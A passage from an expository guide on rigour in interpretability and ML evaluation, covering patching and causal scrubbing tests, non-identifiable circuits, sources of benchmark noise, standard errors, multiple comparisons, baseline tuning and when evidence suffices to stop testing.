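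The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues considered the residual-stream direction a success for DAS, and the reply reproduced that result. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper. The experiments with the whole MLP and with random weights do not rely on the disputed test, and they give good reason to doubt that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP direction. Wu's team would still regard a well-supported case as a discovery about what the network could do.

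### Comparing a part with the whole

By late 2026, researchers had a simpler check for learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of patching a direction and copying the entire activation at the same place. Copying the entire activation involves no training, so it can only pass on what the network itself computed there.

Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. In one example, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Copying in its entire final activation from a review with the opposite verdict moved the answer exactly as much as changing the review itself. If that change counts as 1 unit, copying only the part along a direction trained by DAS moved the answer by 2.98 units. To a good approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must move the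 answer back by about 2 units. DAS found the part with the largest effect because its training rewarded larger effects.

Across 78 tasks and six small models, patching the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the film-review model, patching the whole activation moved the answer by 0.09 units, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Most of the excess arose because patching the direction made later heads attend more to that word. Holding attention fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect.

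Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation rather than to change the answer as much as possible. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated a concept more cleanly. They recommend reporting the whole activation's effect alongside that of any learned direction. If the direction changes the output but the whole activation does not, the result is not evidence that the network uses that location.

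This check does not settle the earlier dispute. It would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, which has an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole activation. But the residual-stream direction that both sides accept also has a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. In the copying network, the check would miss the misleading direction because it has the same effect as the whole activation. The check measures how much of an effect the network produces at a location, and a direction can match that amount through the wrong mechanism.

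### Causal scrubbing

Patching tests one component or direction at a time, but a full explanation covers many parts at once. Causal scrubbing tests such an explanation by replacing everything that should not matter if the explanation is correct, then checking whether the network still works.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and component C don't matter. If this is right, the network should tolerate two kinds of replacement:

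- The researcher can swap activations that should mean the same thing. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other.
- She can replace anything irrelevant with its value on a random input. This includes C's output, and also the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the average performance with the unmodified network's.

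The team tested their explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. They scored the network on a scale where 100% is its normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The explanation consisted of three claims about which heads matter, how two of them check the number of brackets and the first bracket, and how another checks the nesting. The network kept 88% of its performance when they tested the first two claims together, 84% with the first and third, and 72% with all three. More specific claims allow more of the network's internals to be replaced, so they have more chances to be wrong.

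The method gave a worse result for the usual account of a well-known circuit, the pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. In a two-layer model, that account preserved only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team allowed the later head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and treated three other heads separately. The usual account had the right components but omitted much of what made them work.

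A low score shows that the explanation has left out or misdescribed something that matters, but not what it is. A high score is harder to interpret. The claim that every part of the network matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. An explanation can score too well if it omits components that normally suppress a behaviour, because scrambling them may improve performance. For these reasons, Redwood Research treats a successful explanation as open to later refutation, unlike a mathematical proof.

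Nobody has established how high a score should be. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. He later said the project's main contribution was negative results, which helped convince the team to abandon interpretability research. Another participant in the discussion was more positive about very small models, and reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well in his own version of the test. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* showed that three related tests each accept some explanations that another rejects.

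### Three tests for a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each example. If they are equally good, each should outperform the other about half the time. For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit is missing something relevant. To find unnecessary connections, the minimality test has researchers add random connections to the circuit, measure the effect of removing them, and check whether removing any of the original connections has as little effect.

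They applied the tests to two circuits that people had built into networks by hand and four that researchers had found in trained ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the "Mary and John" sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year ("from 1973 to 19…") | Fail | Fail | Fail |
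| Completing a description of computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The hand-built circuits are positive controls, and their results show that a circuit can pass. The failures show only that the other four circuits are imperfect. Shi and colleagues found that all four were far from random subsets of the model. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, so smaller circuits would have described the behaviour about equally well.

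Passing these tests is also weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a poor circuit can pass when there are too few examples to reveal its faults. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model did better on each example. A circuit could therefore pass by doing better on half the examples and worse on the rest, even if its answers were quite different from the model's.

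### When several explanations pass

Even perfect measurements may leave more than one explanation standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons for this non-identifiability.

Underspecification means the observations are too few or too similar to distinguish the explanations. The noun probe had this problem on ordinary sentences, and the "watch" sentences were a way to solve it.

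With overdetermination, the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose components A and B both store the Eiffel Tower's city, and the model answers "Paris" if either is intact. One researcher removes everything except A, finds that the model still works, and reports A as the circuit. Another does the same with B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, and neither contains an unnecessary part. Further tests would show that both researchers are wrong:

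| Removed | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Works | Works |
| B | Works | Fails | Works |
| A and B | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Researchers normally stop after finding one good circuit, so they don't learn how many others exist. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour with no unnecessary parts. Toy networks can't show how often this happens in large models, but larger networks have more components and so more possible circuits.

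Denis Sutter and colleagues found a related problem in 2025 with causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activations. Swapping that part between two inputs should then change the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output. To test this, researchers need a rule, called an alignment map, that translates activations into variables. They then measure the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

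Sutter's team showed that if the map can be any function, researchers can match algorithms even to random networks, which makes the theory trivial. A random network's activations usually still identify the input. A flexible enough map can work out the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required output. The map is then doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn random labels. Limiting the map to linear functions helps, but may not be enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter's team sometimes got a score with a linear map that was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and they found that changing a single direction can have a larger effect than changing the whole activation.

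### Choosing between the survivors

Researchers can respond by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only linear maps or only the smallest circuits. This works best against underspecification, because a simpler explanation is less likely to fit the data by accident. It doesn't help in the example with two pathways, where A and B are equally simple. It also assumes that the true mechanism is among the explanations allowed, so a researcher who considers only linear mechanisms will never find a nonlinear one.

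Richer interventions are the better remedy for overdetermination. Removing A and B separately and then together reveals the backup that a single ablation misses, and swapping activations between inputs can distinguish explanations that removal cannot. But researchers don't know in advance which combinations of components will expose a hidden pathway, and even ten components have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives testing, instead of picking one.

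Others would accept any explanation that predicts well or proves useful. The author who lost confidence in causal scrubbing percentages now prefers practical tests, such as whether an explanation helps researchers find inputs that fool the model. Nanda's team has moved in a similar direction with its proxy tasks. Such tests still need a control, since an explanation of a random network might do equally well on a badly chosen task. Explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input can also differ on new ones, which matters a great deal if the purpose is to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

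Successfully editing a fact in one layer of a language model doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. A method called ROME changes a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by adjusting the weights of one MLP. Other researchers had noticed that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to changing one direction in the activations, and that this change has almost no effect without its disconnected part. ROME may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway. This is a problem for someone using the edit to learn where the original model stored the fact, but not for someone who only wants to change the model's answer to "Rome".

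## When is a measured improvement larger than noise?

A researcher who compares two probes, two circuits or two ways of training a model usually ends up with a difference between two scores. Suppose a language model answers 15 of 30 questions correctly on a mathematics test and 17 after a new kind of training, so its score rises from 50% to 57%. The score could easily have moved that much if she had repeated the first test without changing anything.

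### Where the variation comes from

Two scores for the same method can differ for at least five reasons:

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the examples | Train again with other seeds |
| Sampling of answers | The tokens the model happens to pick, since it usually chooses them partly at random | Ask the same questions again |
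| Choice of questions | Which questions ended up in the test | Calculate it from the spread of scores across questions |
| Prompt wording | Instructions, examples and answer format | Try several reasonable prompts |
| Hardware and software | Memory limits, time limits and the program that marks the answers | Repeat the test on another system |

Rerunning a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this variation can be ignored only if those particular questions are all that matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. A researcher who claims that a model is better at mathematics has to account for how the result might have differed with other mathematics questions.

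The size of each source of noise varies widely between projects. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which had AI agents improve a small language model, most standard deviations (the typical distance of a run from the average) across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a much larger model three times with the same recipe, and the differences between runs were larger than the gain from any change to the data or recipe.

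When a model is retrained and retested, its score varies because of both randomness in training and the limited number of test questions. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained several systems with five random seeds each. Two of them were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1 point or less on tests with over 3,000 questions and over 2 points on a test with 125. The same training runs produced both figures, so the small test probably caused much of the extra spread.

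Hardware matters most when a model has to do things as well as answer questions. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, under six resource settings ranging from a strict limit to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the model use methods that need more computing resources, so the test measured a somewhat different skill. Anthropic advises distrusting leads of under 3 points unless the setups are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used the same approach to set the resource limits in version 4.0.

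### The standard error of a score

For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. It estimates how far the score would typically move if the researcher drew a new set of questions of the same kind and the model answered each once. For 30 questions at 50%, it is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. One question is worth 3.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 32% to 68%, so the two extra correct answers are well within the noise. She would need 2,500 questions to bring the standard error down to 1 point.

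The formula assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so ignoring it would make the measurement seem about three times as precise as it was. The problem may be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

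A researcher can reduce the noise from sampling by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

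### Comparing two models on the same questions

Researchers can often get a much more sensitive comparison without collecting any more data. Suppose an old and a new model both take a 1,000-question test:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 450 | 90 |
| New model wrong | 50 | 410 |

The new model scores 54% and the old one 50%. A researcher who knows only those totals has to combine their standard errors, which are both about 1.6 points:

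SE of the difference = √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2 points

The 4-point gap is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional 1.96.

For a paired comparison, she instead calculates the difference d on each question. It is +1 on the 90 questions that only the new model got right, −1 on the 50 that only the old one did, and 0 on the other 860. Then:

SE of the difference = √(variance of d / n) = √(0.138/1,000) ≈ 1.2 points

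The gap is now 3.4 standard errors. Pairing helps because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard. When she compares the totals, she has to allow for the possibility that one model got easier questions, which cannot have happened here because both models answered the same ones.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares systems with McNemar's test, which uses only the number of questions that each system gets right and the other gets wrong. Here the test statistic is (|90 − 50| − 1)²/(90 + 50) = 10.9, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 30-question test is too small even with pairing. Even if the newly trained model kept all 15 correct answers and gained two, the models would disagree on only two questions, and two equally good models would have both disagreements favour the same model half the time.

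Pairing works best when combined with averaging over repeated answers. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that if a researcher compares total scores, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Choosing the best run

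Suppose a researcher trains a model ten times and reports the best run. If the runs differ only by chance and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the best run adds nearly 8 points to the reported score without any real improvement. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 above.

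When a researcher retests the best of her training runs, its advantage will disappear if it came from luck in the sampled answers. If it came from a lucky training seed, the model may really be better and do well again, but that doesn't show that her method is better than a rival she trained only once. She should compare the two methods' averages, or give both the same number of attempts and test the best model from each on new questions.

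The same problem arises when researchers compare many methods. With a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 30% in seven independent tests and 64% in 20. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

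A researcher has to count every comparison she made, including those she doesn't report. *evalci* (2026) ranked nine language models by their scores on a general knowledge test. Ranking nine models involves comparing all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs next to each other in the ranking. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of those eight gaps were not significant.

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, applied the Bonferroni correction to variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Researchers have published many variants, usually claiming an improvement. Li trained a small model five times with each of 20 methods, DPO and 19 alternatives, and tested it on school mathematics problems. The best alternative, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which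 would normally count as significant but is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Only one alternative differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

Li's conclusion that the apparent improvements are noise is stronger than the data support. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, but this can't be right, since a 4-point difference was not statistically significant. Li also used each variant's published settings without tuning them.

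Li discovered that the software ignored the seed when ordering the training data, so supposedly separate runs could be identical. In the comparison of variants, 12 of the 20 methods finished all five runs with exactly the same training error. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods, not including ORPO, and their ranking did not change. A researcher who sees no variation between seeds should check that changing the seed affects the run.

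### Rerunning claimed gains in reasoning

Reinforcement learning researchers had run into these problems years earlier, with programs that learned to play games or control simulated robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues varied only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that when Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results on a set of Atari games in 2021, accounting for statistical uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.

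By early 2025, many teams were reporting that reinforcement learning made small language models much better at mathematics. They often tested this on AIME, an American competition whose 2024 papers contain just 30 problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the published models on six mathematics benchmarks. They used the same hardware and marking program for every model, chose good settings for each, and averaged results over ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the rest.

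The researchers first measured how much scores moved when nothing important changed. On the 2024 AIME, most models had a standard deviation of 2 to 8 points between runs. The paper's text gives 5 to 15 points for its small tests, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so the higher figure is probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points.

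One model's score also varied by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Some of that variation was probably sampling noise. If each score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst scores from five identical clusters would still differ by about 4 points.

These are some of the results for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
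|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 problems, but Hochlehnert and colleagues considered its gain on the 2025 problems too small to count. They accepted only DeepScaleR as a clear improvement across benchmarks. The starting model's scores on the 2024 test had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs would on average score about 36%, nearly as high as DeepScaleR's average.

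They may have been too strict in classing STILL-3 as no significant improvement. Its lead of 6 points on the 2024 test is about 2.6 standard errors when both scores are averages of ten runs. Scores from individual runs of the two models overlap, but the averages vary much less. STILL-3 is therefore probably better on those 30 problems. It led by only 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, so the evidence that it is better at mathematics in general is much weaker.

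Other gains were larger than noise. Reinforcement learning raised a different starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 52% to 74% on MATH-500. However, Qwen's own version of that model, trained to follow instructions, scored 75%, which makes the gain much less interesting. Training on worked solutions written by larger models gave large improvements that carried over to the 2025 problems. The study covers small models from one period and does not show that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning.

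Misleadingly low starting scores also inflated some claimed gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, the study of random rewards. In most, the score reported for the untrained model was well below its official score or its scores on standardised tests. In several, the trained model did worse than the untrained model does when tested properly.

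### Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Averaging over seeds doesn't help if the baseline has bad settings, because every run will be bad. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined language models built on the LSTM, a type of network from the 1990s. They found that two published improvements came from more careful tuning rather than from elaborate designs, and that the standard LSTM was best with fair tuning.

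Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in LoRA, a cheap way of adapting a language model by training a small set of extra weights. They checked 64 papers that proposed improved versions and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then compared ten methods over a wide range of learning rates. These are the scores for plain LoRA and one variant, PiSSA, on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs:

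| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

A researcher who tested PiSSA and LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002 would report that PiSSA wins by 3 points. At 0.0011, she would report that LoRA wins by 4. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the gap is 0.2 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Using identical settings for both methods favours whichever method those settings suit better.

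Lee and colleagues found that tuned methods usually scored within 1 or 2 points of each other across the tasks and models they tried. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise found that plain LoRA scored highest on a set of school mathematics problems once it had a suitable learning rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that at least one variant they did not test has beaten plain LoRA by about 2 points in a full search.

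Equal tuning also means an equal number of attempts. If a researcher tries 20 settings for her own method and three for the baseline, luck alone gives her method an advantage of about one standard deviation, even if the settings make no difference. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) deliberately favours the baseline instead. It tries nine settings for each version of the simpler method and only one for reinforcement learning, so poor tuning of the baseline can't explain a win for reinforcement learning. But if reinforcement learning loses, its lack of tuning might be the reason.

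### The dispute over significance tests

Researchers disagree about how much a significance test adds. In 2019, Sander Greenland and two co-authors, supported by more than 800 signatories, called in *Nature* for scientists to stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. Ioannidis, who had earlier argued with Greenland over false findings in medicine, objected that without such thresholds, biased researchers could claim whatever they liked.

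His worry applies to machine learning, where researchers can easily run another variant and present the highest number as progress. Choosing a threshold in advance makes that harder, but an effect that passes the threshold can still be too small to matter. Suppose two models are tested on 100,000 questions, and exactly one of them is correct on 5% of the questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.07 percentage points, so a lead of 0.2 points is clearly significant, though hardly anyone would change methods for it.

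A large and significant effect may also be confined to one setting. In Li's study, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19 points on the school mathematics problems the models were trained for, but by only half a point on harder ones. The method that ranked last with a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked first with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two methods are equally good. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies training with unreliable rewards, found small differences but acknowledges that they do not establish equivalence. To establish it, the researchers would have had to choose beforehand the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference was smaller.

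A confidence interval is more informative than a statement of whether a result is significant. By Li's figures, the 95% interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO is about 1 to 7 points, before any correction. This suggests a real improvement worth testing again, though the estimate is probably too high because ORPO was the best of 19. Under the conference checklist reproduced in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), authors can support a paper's main claims with error bars, intervals or significance tests, and should state which source of variation these cover. Stating the source matters more than which method they choose, because an error bar for the sampling of answers doesn't measure variation between training seeds.

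### When one run costs too much to repeat

The number of training runs a researcher needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, each method needs about

n = 16σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured σ at about 5 points. A 5-point gain then needs 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. The guide says that many published gains are around 2 points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

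As a compromise, researchers can repeat only the comparisons that the main claim depends on. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) did this with three seeds for each of three ways of training models to write code. The standard deviation across seeds was about half a point or less for a model with 32 billion weights, and up to 1 point for one with 7 billion. But three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured one.

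Measuring the spread on a smaller model is also risky, because the spread can shrink or grow with model size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* the larger model varied less, but Li found that DPO varied more on a model with 3 billion weights than on one with 1.5 billion. Small-scale repeats can still show whether a gain is close to the size of the noise. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, the strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread first, while one leading AI model rarely ran a second seed.

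A researcher who can do only one training run per method can still make the evaluation more precise by using more questions, comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question. She can also average results from several points late in training. Wang gives an example in which averaging over five saved versions of each model raised a difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But this shows only that one trained model is better than another. To attribute the improvement to the method, she would need evidence that a new seed would not have changed the result.

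## When is the evidence good enough to stop testing?

A researcher who can't do another training run still has to decide what to do with the results she has. Another test would nearly always reduce her doubt a little, so if she waits for certainty she will never decide. How much doubt she can accept depends on what she plans to do with the answer and how much harm a wrong answer would cause.

### The cost of being wrong

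Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain B if the claim is true and a loss C if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. This is the same as acting when

p > C/(B + C)

The researcher who suspects that her model uses the noun information her probe found is considering a follow-up experiment that would take a week. She loses that week if she is wrong and expects to come out about a week ahead if she is right, so B and C are equal and the threshold is 0.5.

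A safety monitor needs better evidence than the experiment does. Suppose a company has a probe that reads a language model's activations and raises an alarm when a user seems to want help with something dangerous. If the probe works, the company saves the money it would have paid people to read the conversations. If it doesn't, dangerous requests get through. If the company considers that harm nine times as large as the saving, relying on the probe is worthwhile only when the probability that it works is above 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. An 80% probability, which was high enough for the experiment, is too low for the monitor.

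The threshold can also be very low. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) used an example from Plato, in which Socrates defends inquiry although he can't be sure that it leads to knowledge. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of seeking it, the search is rational even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand. The same reasoning supports spending an afternoon on a research idea that will probably fail.

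The rule only compares acting with doing nothing, but a researcher can also run another test, which is worthwhile only if a possible result would change her decision. Suppose the company is 85% sure that its monitor works, which is odds of 5.7 to 1. The threshold of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, so passing the test has to multiply the odds by at least 1.6. Retesting the noun probe on ordinary sentences had a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. If a test of the monitor were that easy, passing it would not change the company's decision. Passing a test as hard as the "watch" sentences, with a ratio of 8, would raise the company's confidence to 98%.

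Even a perfect test can take more time than it saves. Suppose the researcher is 60% sure of her claim about nouns, and B and C are both one working week. If she starts the follow-up now, she gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 weeks on average. If a perfect test could first tell her whether she was right, she would start only if she was, and would gain 0.6 weeks on average. The test therefore saves her 0.4 weeks on average, or two working days. If it would take longer than that, she should skip it and start the follow-up.

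### Who should set the threshold?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, credits the term to Carl Hempel, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements even in the strictly scientific part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

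Rudner would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In his view, a researcher who uses the conventional 5% significance level has made a judgement about risk, even if she didn't think about it.

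Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid deciding whether to accept a hypothesis by reporting its probability and leaving the decision to others. In his view, anyone who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which requires the same kind of decision.

Jeffrey defended the objection. Suppose scientists test a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate children with it and a vet wants to inoculate pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Reporting a probability would serve both. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which people will use for purposes its discoverer can't foresee. Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

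He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble science in practice. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving them a probability.

Readers of an interpretability paper, like the doctor and the vet, need different amounts of evidence for different purposes. One may want an idea for a follow-up, and another may want to build a monitor. Both can use the size of an effect, its margin of error and a list of the checks it failed to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for their purpose. They can't judge this from the bare conclusion that "the model represents harmful intent", so Jeffrey's advice is sound to that extent.

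But it can't remove every judgement. The researcher still chooses when to stop collecting data, which examples to leave out and whether to publish, and readers can rarely undo those choices. She also can't honestly give an overall probability when she suspects that nobody has thought of the right explanation yet. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele accepted that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument, but revived his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

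### Which test to run first

A claim often has to survive several tests, and a single failure can end the project. Suppose one test takes a day and fails half the time, while another takes ten days and fails a fifth of the time. The researcher runs the second test only if the first succeeds, so the average time she spends is:

- short test first: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 days
- long test first: 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 days

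If the tests fail independently and each produces a result only at the end, she minimises the average time by dividing each test's chance of failure by its length and running the tests in order from the highest figure to the lowest. Here the short test scores 0.5 per day and the long one 0.02, so the short test goes first. If the one-day test failed only 2% of the time and the ten-day test 60%, the long test should go first, because that order would take 10.4 days on average instead of 10.8.

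Some tests visibly fail before they finish, as when a model's training stalls on the third day. This favours running long, risky tests earlier, because a researcher can often abandon them partway through. If failure is equally likely to appear at any moment while a test is running, the test with the highest ln(1/s)/t should go first, where s is the chance of success and t is the length. Take a two-day test that fails 10% of the time and a 20-day test that fails 70% of the time. The short one should go first if failures appear only at the end, and the long one if they can appear at any moment. The difference is small in both cases, and researchers' estimates of these chances are rough, so the calculation is most useful when the options are far apart.

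A researcher can often learn most of what a long test would show without running all of it. Before spending two weeks on a dataset, she can build a few hundred examples and read them. If one part of a system is hard to build, she can use the correct answers in place of that part's output and see how well the whole system does. If the system is still not good enough, the part is not worth building.

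A failed experiment rules out only what the researcher tested. If she runs one probe on one layer and finds no noun information, she has tried only one of many ways to look for it. Before she drops the idea or tries another layer, she needs to find out why the probe failed, because the same cause may make every other version of the experiment fail too.

### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a researcher compares two training methods by running a few seeds and calculating a p-value. If it is above 0.05, she runs a few more seeds and recalculates, stopping once it falls below. Each p-value is correct for the data she has at that moment, but the procedure as a whole gives far more than 5% false positives. When there is no real difference between the methods, the measured difference still fluctuates as results come in, and she stops when it happens to be large enough to bring the p-value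 below 0.05.

For equal batches of data whose average follows a bell curve, the chance of a false positive rises like this:

| Number of times she checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The increase is smaller than it would be for independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data. But if she kept testing indefinitely, she would eventually get a significant result even if there were no effect.

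She can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand. If she wants the option of stopping early, she can plan five checks and require a p-value below 0.01 at each, which keeps the total risk at 5% or less. She can also use a likelihood ratio to compare two hypotheses, provided each is precise enough to give a probability to every possible result. The chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 in favour of the false hypothesis is then at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. This guarantee doesn't hold if she adjusts either hypothesis after seeing the data.

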